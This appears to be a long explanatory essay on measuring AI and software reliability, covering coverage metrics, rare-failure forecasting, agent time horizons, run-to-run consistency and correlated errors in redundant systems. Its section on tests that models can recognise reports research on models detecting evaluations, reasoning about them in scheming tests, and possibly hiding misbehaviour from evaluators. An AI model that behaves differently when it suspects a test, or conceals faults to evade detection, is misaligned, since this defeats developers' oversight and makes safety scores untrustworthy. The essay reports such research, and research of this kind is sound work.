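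Retraining a model after one input changes can make earlier tests of its other inputs out of date. Suppose a café forecasts ice-cream sales from the temperatures at two nearby weather stations, A and B. The readings are almost identical, and the trained model adds five cones per degree at each station. Then somebody replaces the thermometer at A with a less accurate one. After retraining, the model adds one cone per degree at A and nine per degree at B. A three-degree error at B used to shift the forecast by 15 cones and now shifts it by 27, even though nothing at station B has changed.

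Entanglement also means that improving one part can make the whole system worse. Suppose the model always guesses ten cones too low, and a second program adds ten to correct its forecasts. If somebody fixes the model without changing the second program, the corrected forecasts will be ten too high. A conventional program can have the same problem, but an engineer can usually trace which code relies on the old behaviour. In a large network, the dependence may be spread over millions of parameters.

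### Measuring how much of a network the tests have reached

A *code coverage* tool records which lines or branches of a program the tests have run, which makes untested code easy to find. Coverage is nearly useless for a neural network, because the code mostly multiplies and adds, and a single input can run almost all of it, whatever the network has learned.

*DeepXplore* (2017), by Kexin Pei and colleagues, proposed measuring neuron coverage instead. A neuron is a small unit of the network that combines several numbers into one output, and neuron coverage is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. DeepXplore searched for inputs that would activate more neurons and make several networks trained for the same job give different outputs. These differences served as the oracle, much like Weyuker's second program.

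A network can pass a set of tests with full neuron coverage, meaning that the tests activate every neuron, and still be wrong on other inputs. For example, a small network might have two neurons. The first outputs x if x is positive and zero otherwise, and the second outputs −x if x is negative and zero otherwise. The network adds the two outputs, so it computes the absolute value of x. Suppose it is meant to square x. A test with 1 activates the first neuron and a test with −1 activates the second, and both give the right answer, 1. But for an input of 2, the network returns 2 instead of 4.

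In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (2020), Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues made higher neuron coverage one of the goals when generating test inputs. The resulting tests exposed fewer defects. The inputs also looked less natural, and the networks' answers to them were more skewed towards particular labels. This is fairly strong evidence against using neuron coverage as a target, though it doesn't rule out some better measure. Later coverage criteria take account of the distribution of realistic inputs, but Dong and colleagues note that those they reviewed aim to find as many failures as possible, and so don't give a failure rate.

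### Tests that the model can recognise

A failure rate measured in testing applies to real use only if the system behaves the same way in both. A conventional program can violate this condition too, as in Ladkin and Littlewood's example of the hidden maintenance mode. Tests of a language model often look different from real use. If the model can distinguish the two, it may behave differently in each, and running more of the same tests won't reveal the difference.

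In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could tell evaluations from real use. They used 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a user or an evaluator was likely to receive the output. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

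The 12 models had AUROCs from 0.76 to 0.89 at telling test transcripts from real ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The newest model from each of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did better than that company's older ones.

Part of this may reflect writing style. In a cross-comparison by Li and colleagues, every model rated transcripts by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use. Among real-use transcripts, differences in which model had generated them explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores, when they should have explained none. The real transcripts also came from public sources, which may not resemble any one company's traffic.

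These figures measure what models can do when asked, not whether they raise the question themselves and act on the answer. Li and colleagues summarise some earlier evidence on this. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about evaluations in up to a third of runs in its tests for *scheming*, the covert pursuit of unintended goals. Anthropic reported that the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected a test rose from 20 to 80 per cent over its training. A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it, so these rates are lower bounds.

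Several research groups have altered the internal signals that accompany models' awareness of being tested, and the models' safety-relevant behaviour changed. This is the most troubling result for a tester because it links recognising a test to behaving differently, though it doesn't measure how far off any particular safety score is.

One possible remedy is to build tests from real conversations. Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed deleting the last reply and having the model under test write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the original model still influenced the scores even when they replaced the last nine messages.

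A good result is also harder to interpret when a model can detect that it is being tested. METR found it reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also detect something worse. It added that a future model with far fewer visible faults could be more worrying, since it might have learned to evade detection. METR doesn't think an ordinary evaluation before release can distinguish a model that behaves well from one that hides its misbehaviour. Telling them apart would take deep access to the developer's internal systems.

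### Searching for rare failures

Even with a perfect oracle and realistic tests, a tester who draws inputs at random needs an enormous number of them to find a rare failure. She can find it with far fewer if she has some idea which inputs might trigger it.

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained five agents to drive a simulated car and five to keep a simulated human body standing. These agents were control programs, not language models. The median agent on the standing task fell about once in 110,000 episodes. Random testing would need more than 300,000 episodes, more than the agent's training took, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it fall at least once.

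A finished agent fails too rarely to reveal much about what makes it fail. Earlier versions of the same agent failed often during training, so Uesato and colleagues used those records to train a second network to predict the risk of failure from the starting position. They then drew a batch of starting positions, ran the finished agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. The median number of episodes needed was 33 for the humanoid and 5 for the car, compared with 110,000 and 1,000 with random testing. When the reduction was calculated separately for each agent, the median was 3,100-fold for the humanoid and 198-fold for the car.

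Finding a failure quickly doesn't reveal how often it would happen in use. To estimate that, the tester has to correct for having looked in risky places. If she tests a starting position ten times as often as it would occur naturally, each failure there counts as a tenth of a failure. Uesato and colleagues used this correction to estimate failure rates to within a factor of three, with 95 per cent reliability. They needed 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. These reductions in episodes, about 14-fold and 34-fold, are the relevant ones for a reliability claim, and they are much smaller than the reductions for finding a single failure.

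The method assumes that the finished agent fails in much the same situations as its weaker predecessors. If it fails in a new way, the predictor will steer the tester away from that failure, and with a limited number of tests the estimated failure rate will often be too low. This seems a serious worry for language models, since a weak model may be unable to break into its own test environment. Uesato and colleagues also had an unusually easy oracle, because they only had to check whether the car had hit a wall or the humanoid's head had dropped below a set height.

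### Forecasting failures from the worst results so far

Searching can also turn up failures so unlikely that no user would encounter them. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead try to learn more from tests that the model passes.

A language model's replies vary from run to run, so a question that gets a safe answer today might still get a dangerous one once in 10,000 tries. Jones and colleagues call the probability of a dangerous answer the question's *elicitation probability*. They measure it for every question in a test set, then look at how the highest values rise as the set gets larger. If p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n questions, they find that −log p often shrinks by roughly the same factor each time n grows tenfold.

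Suppose the riskiest of 100 questions produces the bad answer once in 10^4 tries, and the riskiest of 1,000 does so once in 10^3. The exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter with each tenfold increase in questions, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 questions and about 1.69 for 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 questions would then produce the bad answer about once in 49 tries, even though the tester had perhaps never seen a bad answer. The real method uses the same reasoning but fits a line to the ten highest values in the test set.

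A dangerous answer can become likely over many questions even if no single question is especially risky. If each of 100,000 questions independently has a one-in-100,000 chance of a dangerous answer, the chance of at least one such answer is about 63 per cent.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to predict the worst of 90,000, 86 per cent of their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72 per cent came that close, and 34 per cent underestimated the true value. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the questions instead of just the riskiest, gave underestimates 72 per cent of the time. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one exact sentence, which can be calculated directly from the model.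 In a smaller experiment that sampled whole replies and checked them for a telltale keyword, the forecasts remained fairly accurate.

The method needs a list of behaviours to look for, so it can't be used to predict a failure nobody has thought of. The deployments in the experiments were at most a thousand times larger than the test sets, while a popular model may receive billions of questions a day. Jones and colleagues argue that reaching that scale takes only a little more extrapolation on a logarithmic plot. That may be right, but Butler and Finelli's fitted line for program A1 looked reasonable on a logarithmic plot too, and it was already too optimistic by the last measurement.

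Finally, the forecast assumes that the test questions come from the same distribution as the real ones. Developers can come closer to meeting this assumption by sampling questions from past use, as long as future users ask similar ones. An attacker who rewrites each question after seeing the model's last answer draws from a different distribution, and Jones and colleagues did not test their forecasts against such an attacker.

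## Do larger and more capable systems fail at random less often?

A larger language model usually answers more questions correctly than a smaller one from the same family. Yet in 2024 Zhou and colleagues published a *Nature* paper titled *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. Part of the difficulty is that "reliable" can mean failing rarely or failing in ways that people can anticipate, and a system can improve at one while getting worse at the other. People also give more capable models longer tasks, which offer more chances to fail.

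### Errors over many steps

Suppose a task has 100 steps and a mistake on any of them ruins it. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and its errors are independent, it completes the task with probability 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To succeed 99 per cent of the time, it can get only about one step in 10,000 wrong.

| Errors per step | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 1,000 steps |
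|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

If an agent's error rate per step falls tenfold, it can do tasks ten times as long with about the same chance of success. A company that switches to such an agent and lengthens its tasks to match will therefore see about the same share of them fail as before.

In this arithmetic, every wrong step ruins the task, but an agent may notice a mistake and fix it. If e is the error rate per step and the agent repairs a share r of its errors, the chance that a step ruins the task is e(1 − r). With e at 1 per cent, an agent that repairs nine errors in ten completes 100 steps about 90 per cent of the time. One that repairs 99 in 100 completes them 99 per cent of the time, the same as an agent that makes a hundredth as many errors and repairs none. If each repair takes five extra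 steps, the average task grows only from 100 steps to about 105.

The repair has to come in time, though. An agent booking a train can correct a misread date before it pays, but afterwards it may be unable to get a refund. An error can also cause more errors, as when an agent writes a wrong figure in its notes and relies on it later. There is some evidence that recovery has improved. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, read a sample of agent transcripts and judged that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating actions that hadn't worked.

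### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

When researchers run an agent several times on the same task, they can report *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, or *pass^k*, the probability that all k succeed.

Two hypothetical agents both succeed on 80 per cent of attempts. Agent A always solves the same 80 tasks out of 100 and never solves the other 20. Agent B has an 80 per cent chance of solving each task on every attempt. For A, pass@5 and pass^5 are both 80 per cent. For B, pass@5 is 99.97 per cent and pass^5 is 33 per cent.

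Agent B is better when someone can recognise a correct answer, as a programmer with good automated tests can, because five attempts almost always include one. Agent A is better for handling refunds without supervision, because its operator can find out which requests it gets wrong and send those to a person. A benchmark that runs each task once gives both agents the same score, apart from chance variation.

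### A half-life for agents

METR measures progress with a *time horizon*, the length of task at which it estimates that an agent succeeds half the time. A task's length is the time a person needs to do it, not the time the agent takes. An 80 per cent horizon is the length at which the estimated success rate is 80 per cent.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why agents do worse on longer tasks. In his model, an agent that hasn't yet failed has the same chance of failing in each further minute of a task, where task length is measured by how long a human would take. Survival statisticians call this chance the *hazard*. If the hazard is constant, the success rate declines exponentially with task length, and the 50 per cent horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a 50 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task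 would then have a 25 per cent chance of completing a two-hour task.

The model predicts the horizon for any success rate from a single measurement. The 80 per cent horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.32, times the 50 per cent horizon, the 99 per cent horizon about a seventieth of the 50 per cent horizon, and the 99.9 per cent horizon about a seven-hundredth. Each further nine in the success rate divides the horizon by ten, so an agent's 50 per cent horizon has to double a little more than three times to offset the reduction.

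METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of 59 minutes at a 50 per cent success rate and 15 minutes at 80 per cent, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to his prediction of 0.32, given how noisy the data were. But Kwa and colleagues, who made the estimates, found that models' 80 per cent horizons were generally four to six times shorter than their 50 per cent horizons. These ratios, from 0.17 to 0.25, are all below Ord's prediction.

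Claude Opus 4.5 fitted the constant-hazard model much worse. The Decoder, in *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, reported METR's estimates of its time horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success and 27 minutes at 80 per cent. With a constant hazard, the 80 per cent horizon would have been 93 minutes. The ratio of the 80 per cent horizon to the 50 per cent horizon was 0.09, and it stayed low for the next model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives that model a 50 per cent horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes on a newer set of tasks, and its figures imply an 80 per cent horizon of little more than an hour.

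### Two horizons from one curve

METR fits one curve to all of a model's results, p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β), where p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50 per cent horizon and β is the slope. Opus 4.5's horizons of 27 minutes at 80 per cent success and five hours at 50 per cent both come from this curve, so they are not separate measurements of its success on tasks of those lengths. The 80 per cent horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β), so the ratio between the two horizons depends only on the slope. A ratio of 0.09 means a β of about 0.58, while Ord's 0.32 would need about 1.22. The fitted curve for Opus 4.5 is therefore unusually flat, and its results at any task length might be the reason.

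Failures on very easy tasks are one likely reason. The curve makes failure on a task of a few seconds almost impossible, so a handful of such failures can flatten the whole curve. METR tested this by counting every task shorter than 15 minutes as a success for Opus 4.6. The 80 per cent horizon almost doubled, to over two hours, as expected. But the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones.

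The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80 per cent of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. When nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimates its length, and 80 per cent of those estimates fall within a factor of four. This noise tends to lower the 80 per cent horizon. Until METR corrected it in March 2026, an error in the fitting method also made every curve slightly too flat. The Opus 4.5 figures predate the correction.

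METR compared several kinds of curve by how well they predicted results on tasks left out of the fit. The best predictions came from giving all models the same slope rather than fitting a separate slope for each. This weakens any conclusion specific to Opus 4.5, because the differences in slope between models may be mostly noise. The constant-hazard model could still be wrong, since the shared slope could be flatter than it requires.

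### Does the risk of failure fall as a task goes on?

Hamilton (2026) objected that METR's curve gives "an illusion of perfection" on short tasks, when even the best systems sometimes fail at random. He instead fitted a Weibull curve, in which the probability of completing a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^k), where s sets the time scale. The hazard is constant when k is 1, which gives Ord's curve, and falls as the task goes on when k is below 1.

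Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly clustered around 0.6. In February 2026 Ord accepted the result in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and withdrew his earlier hypothesis. With k at 0.6, the 80 per cent horizon is 0.15 times the 50 per cent horizon. That would give Opus 4.5 an 80 per cent horizon of about 44 minutes, still well above 27 minutes. Ord had expected this model to have an unusually low k and was puzzled that it didn't.

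A falling hazard could mean that an agent which gets through the start of a task has understood it and is therefore less likely to fail later, but a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same curve even if the hazard is constant within each task, as Ord noted in 2025. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half the tasks and ten minutes on the rest. On one-hour tasks, it succeeds at 93 per cent of the easy kind and 2 per cent of the hard kind, or 47 per cent overall. If every task had the same constant hazard, its success rate on two-hour tasks would be 0.47 squared, or 22 per cent. Its success rate is instead 44 per cent, because it already failed nearly all the hard tasks at one hour, so doubling their length barely lowers the overall rate.

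In *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, Zhao (2026) proves that no curve of METR's or Hamilton's type, however precisely measured, can rule out a hazard that rises within each task. Repeated runs can reveal more. If the hazard is constant within each task, two runs of a one-hour task carry the same total risk as one run of a two-hour task of the same kind, so the agent should succeed in both one-hour runs as often as it succeeds in one two-hour run. In the example, both figures are 44 per cent.

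In METR's data, agents repeat their successes more often than this rule predicts. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which requiring four successes in four runs shortened the 50 per cent horizon by a factor of 2.3 to 2.4, whereas a constant hazard would shorten it by a factor of four. Zhao also cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian in which 83 per cent of the sets of repeated runs were all successes or all failures, compared with about 60 per cent if the runs had been independent. So these agents resemble Agent A more than one would guess from their average scores.

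Zhao's own tests found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model, and some evidence of a rising one in the five strongest models in METR's older data. But the tests assume that separate runs of a task are independent and that difficulty varies in the same way at every task length, and Zhao can't confirm either assumption from the data. In METR's newer data, the evidence for a rising hazard disappears when Zhao uses only tasks that METR had timed people doing. Longer tasks may also be harder per minute. To settle the matter, experimenters would have to run the same task at several lengths. The paper is a single-author preprint, and Zhao discloses that AI assistants did much of the mathematical derivation and wrote the code, so it needs independent checking.

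The dispute matters most for tasks that people would want to hand over completely. According to Ord, Hamilton's curve gives a 99 per cent horizon only a twentieth as long as METR's does, and the data don't show which is right. Kwa and colleagues said they couldn't confidently measure horizons even at 95 per cent. Supporting a claim of 99 per cent success at one task length takes about 300 independent runs at that length without a failure. METR's newer set has about 230 tasks in total, from one second to more than 20 hours long.

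### Fifteen models, run five times each

A longer horizon means that an agent succeeds more often, but it doesn't show whether the agent will do the same thing tomorrow or can tell when it has made a mistake. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured these properties separately in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models were released between early 2024 and mid-2026, and the newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

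Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 general assistant tasks that involve browsing the web, handling files and reasoning over several steps. In τ-bench, the agent serves simulated airline customers who want to change bookings or get refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26.

Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Rabanser and colleagues also gave it five paraphrases of each instruction, made its tools fail with a probability of 20 per cent, and changed details such as date formats and field names. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. Another language model, GPT-4o, checked the records for broken rules, such as an excessive refund or a skipped identity check.

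One of the twelve measures used by Rabanser and colleagues is *outcome consistency*. If an agent succeeds on a share p of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is (2p − 1)^2. An agent that succeeds in all five of five attempts scores 1, as does an agent that fails all five, while an agent that succeeds in three scores 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness to changed conditions, and the quality of the agent's confidence ratings. They keep safety separate because an average could hide a rare but severe violation.

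Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability improved only a little, moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some did noticeably worse when the same request was reworded. Outcome consistency stayed low even for the newest models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order.

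The newest models broke fewer rules, and wrong charges or refunds remained the most common violation. Calibration also improved, meaning that stated confidence came closer to the actual success rate. But a model that gives 70 per cent confidence after every task and succeeds on 70 per cent of them is perfectly calibrated, even though its ratings don't show which results to check. On τ-bench, newer models got better at giving their successes higher ratings than their failures. On GAIA they didn't, and some of the most recent ones got worse.

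Larger models generally had better calibration, robustness and safety, and were more reliable on average, but smaller models were often equally consistent or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem. The scoring method is a simpler explanation for at least part of this. A small model that always fails a hard task gets a perfect consistency score for it, while a larger model that sometimes succeeds scores lower. A user would normally still prefer the larger model, unless an occasional success led them to trust it with work that it usually gets wrong.

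Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their two benchmarks cover only a small part of what agents do, and that they ran each benchmark with only one set of agent software. They also note that their choice of measures is partly subjective and that the model they used to judge safety can make mistakes. They didn't test deliberate attacks. Their results are reasonable evidence that accuracy and reliability can improve at different rates, but the size of the gap depends heavily on how they built the score.

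### Why the same settings give different answers

The repeated runs differed even when Rabanser and colleagues turned off the usual source of randomness. A setting called *temperature* controls how much chance enters the model's choice of each piece of text. At zero, the model should always take the likeliest piece, so the same question should always produce the same reply. (The reasoning models didn't offer this setting, so those ran with their usual one.)

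The remaining variation comes from how the hardware does arithmetic. Computers round numbers to a fixed number of digits, so the order of addition can affect a total. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100 twice, and the answer is 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. A company's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests can change the order of additions inside the model. When two possible next pieces of text are almost equally likely, a rounding difference can reverse their ranking, and everything the model writes afterwards may differ.

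A tester may be unable to reproduce a failure, even with the same prompt and settings, because other work on the server can affect the model's output, and the developer's customers can't see or control that work.

### Consistent errors and scattered errors

*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of a model's error is the same every time. It divides error into bias, the error in the model's average behaviour, and variance, the error from its answers differing between attempts. Its main measure, *error-incoherence*, is the share of total error that comes from variance. A value of 0 means the model always makes the same mistakes.

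In programming tasks, if a model's code fails an automated test in a share q of attempts, its error on that test is q. This error is the sum of a squared bias of q^2 and a variance of q(1 − q). Incoherence is the variance divided by the error, which is 1 − q for that test.

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks included multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, the programming problems in SWE-bench Verified, and questions about AI safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. In one example, which they chose for its high variance, Claude Sonnet 4 switched between two opposite answers about disconnection almost every time.

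Errors were more incoherent on questions where models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Such questions are usually harder, so Hägele and colleagues also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning were substantially more incoherent but about as accurate as shorter ones. Yet when the researchers *allowed* models more reasoning, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. This suggests that long reasoning does not itself cause incoherence, but may be a sign that the model is having difficulty.

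In the Qwen3 family, larger models made fewer errors on questions of every difficulty. On easy questions, the remaining errors were more consistent. On the hardest questions, bias fell faster than variance, so the remaining errors were more scattered, though Hägele and colleagues call this trend noisy. They saw a similar pattern in the Gemma 3 family, but Llama 3 was an exception on the general-knowledge questions.

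Incoherence can rise even as failures and variance fall. A model that fails a test in 15 of 30 attempts has a variance of 0.25 and an incoherence of 50 per cent. A better model that fails in only three of 30 has a lower variance, 0.09, but an incoherence of 90 per cent. Incoherence is therefore bound to rise somewhat when a model goes from failing a test often to failing it rarely. The result for easy questions shows that other factors also matter. Errors in the answer key may be one of them, because a good model "fails" a wrongly marked question every time, which counts as bias.

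Scattered failures still make a tester's work harder. One attempt is enough to find a failure that happens every time, but a tester needs 29 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing one that happens a tenth of the time. A user who gets one good result from the better model also learns less than they might think, because the next attempt at the same task may fail.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of very capable AI on complex tasks are more likely to look like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This conclusion goes far beyond their data, which come mostly from questions and programming problems with a clear right answer and from models released in 2025 or earlier. They point out that their tasks did not involve badly specified training goals, and they expect consistent errors to dominate as a model becomes more capable if developers train it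 towards the wrong goal.

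## Do backups and independent checks make up for unreliable parts?

Voting would help Agent B, the hypothetical agent with an 80 per cent chance of solving any task on each attempt. If its operator runs it three times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right about 90 per cent of the time, and with five runs about 94 per cent. Agent A gains nothing from voting because it always fails the same 20 tasks in 100. Voting is a form of *redundancy*, which means giving one job to several components so that the system survives when some of them fail. Redundancy helps less when the components tend to fail together.

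### Three versions and a vote

Redundancy works well against wear. If three pumps are in separate rooms and run on separate power supplies, a worn bearing in one doesn't affect the others. Three copies of a program, however, contain the same faults and fail on the same inputs. *N-version programming* is meant to avoid this. Separate teams write different programs from the same specification, and the system acts on the majority answer.

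*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) calculates the chance that at least two of three versions of a program fail on the same run, assuming that the versions fail independently. If each version fails with probability p, that chance is 3p² − 2p³, or about 3 in 10^12 when p is one in a million. A tester can check the one-in-a-million figure with three million runs of each version without a failure, but nobody could check 3 in 10^12 directly. If the versions were independent, engineers could calculate the smaller figure from the tests of each version.

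Multiplying the versions' failure probabilities is meaningful only if the versions fail independently. For a system that runs once a second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of failure in an hour at about one in 100 million if the versions are independent. If independence can't be assumed, the chance could be anywhere from zero to about one in 100. The system fails whenever two versions fail together, so it fails at least as often as any one pair does. To claim a failure probability below 10^−9, engineers must therefore show that every pair's joint failure probability is below 10^−9. Butler and Finelli see no realistic way to do this except by measuring joint failures directly, which requires the impossibly long tests that redundancy was supposed to avoid.

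A long test with no joint failure can also mislead. In their example, each version fails about once in 100,000 hours, so under independence a given pair would fail together once in 10^10 hours. Suppose joint failures actually happen once in 10^7 hours. A test lasting 100 years covers about 880,000 hours and has a 92 per cent chance of showing no joint failure. Engineers who took this as proof of independence would claim a failure rate more than 300 times too low.

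### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Twenty-seven students at two universities, working separately, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Every program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more inputs. Butler and Finelli report that the programs failed on an average of about 7 inputs in 10,000. Programs failed on the same input far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99 per cent confidence level.

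Algirdas Avižienis, who had pioneered N-version programming, and other critics of the result objected that the students had not followed the method's rules for developing diverse versions. Knight and Leveson published a reply in 1990, and other researchers' experiments have since confirmed their conclusion. Butler and Finelli point out that in any such experiment, joint failures show up in a reasonable time only if the programs fail fairly often. Experiments can therefore show that moderately reliable programs don't fail independently, but they can't show that failures are independent in programs reliable enough to fly an aircraft.

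Diversity can still be worth having. Burns and Littlewood, in *Reasoning about the Reliability of Multi-Version, Diverse Real-Time Systems*, note that even in Knight and Leveson's data, voting among three versions improved reliability considerably on average. Some aircraft flight controls and railway signalling systems with diverse software have also proved very reliable in long service. But Burns and Littlewood think it is essentially as hard to work out how much a particular system has gained as to assess the whole system as a black box.

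### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Programmers who never communicate can still make the same mistakes because they face the same hard cases. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee modeled this in 1985. In their model, an input's difficulty, θ(x), is the share of all the versions competent teams might write that fail on input x. A version picked at random fails with probability p, the average of θ over the inputs that the system receives. Two versions picked separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². The average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance, so the probability of joint failure is p² + Var(θ), which is higher than the p² for independent failures unless every input is equally hard.

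Suppose 1 per cent of inputs each cause half of all versions to fail, and the other inputs cause no failures. Then p is 0.5 per cent, and if failures were independent, two versions would fail together on 0.0025 per cent of inputs. In fact they fail together on a quarter of the hard 1 per cent, or 0.25 per cent of all inputs, which is 100 times as many.

A vote among three versions doesn't help in this example. On a hard input, the chance that at least two of the three fail is one half, the same as for one version alone. Voting reduces failures on inputs where fewer than half of the versions fail and increases them where more than half do. If 80 per cent of versions failed on each hard input, the majority would be wrong on about 90 per cent of those inputs.

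Littlewood and Douglas Miller later extended the model to versions that teams build by two deliberately different methods. In the extended model, the variance is replaced by a covariance, which measures whether inputs that are hard for one method also tend to be hard for the other. If they tend to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative, and the two versions fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. But someone still has to find two such methods and show that they behave this way.

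### Programs written by coding agents

Hiring several teams to write the same program is expensive, but an AI coding agent can produce another version cheaply. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with agents in place of students in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to get 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200-test screening. In a run of a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times. About 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the joint failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

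Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed. But if the programs had failed independently, the average group would have failed less than once.

The same figures suggest that many of the group failures came from inputs on which many programs failed at once, as Eckhardt and Lee's model predicts. On average, each of the 429 inputs caused about 31 per cent of the groups to fail (131 divided by 429). An input on which only two of the 48 programs fail can cause at most 0.3 per cent of the groups to fail.

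*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) studied more varied programs, written by 12 models for 224 contest-style problems. A vote among five versions raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the versions had failed independently. When all the versions came from one model, the vote achieved less than 30 per cent of the expected gain. Changing the model made much more difference than changing the programming language or the wording of the request.

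### Language models that share errors

Votes and checks also depend on models making different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models pick the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, pairs did so 60 per cent of the time, against 33 per cent by chance. Among 349 models on another, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Pairs from the same company shared more errors, and so did pairs of more accurate models, even when their companies and designs differed.

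Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with accuracy in 130 models, using a measure that corrects for chance agreement. Two independent models that are each 90 per cent accurate will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If two such models are instead both right or both wrong on 91 per cent, the simplest form of the correction gives (91 − 82) / (100 − 82), or 0.5, where 0 means independence and 1 means complete overlap. Their measure also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and uses the probability each model gives to each option.

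Faulty answer keys could explain part of the trend. If a key marks the wrong option as correct, two good models that both choose the right one will appear to share an error. Multiple-choice questions also limit how models can differ, so it isn't clear how far these numbers apply to written answers.

If three models are each right about 82 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote should be right 91 per cent of the time. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026), a vote among three models with about that accuracy was right 82.9 per cent of the time. On the legal questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 per cent of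 the questions, but the majority often outvoted it.

In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), 15 leading models all gave wrong answers to the same 22 of 680 questions, so no method of choosing among their answers could have got those questions right. This rate of about 3 per cent is far higher than the correlations between pairs of models would suggest, though the estimate rests on only those 22 questions.

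### One model checking another

Developers often use the same model for an agent that does a job and a second agent that reviews it. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports an experiment with 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed work to another. When both used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90 per cent of the tasks that at least one of them failed. If two agents fail equally often and overlap this much, the second would succeed on only about 5 per cent of the tasks the first failed. Switching the second agent to a different model reduced the overlap significantly, but using one from a different vendor brought no significant further reduction. Some of the overlap may come from the second agent inheriting the first's mistakes, since it worked from what the first handed over. The paper is a preprint, and other groups should repeat the experiment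 with stronger models.

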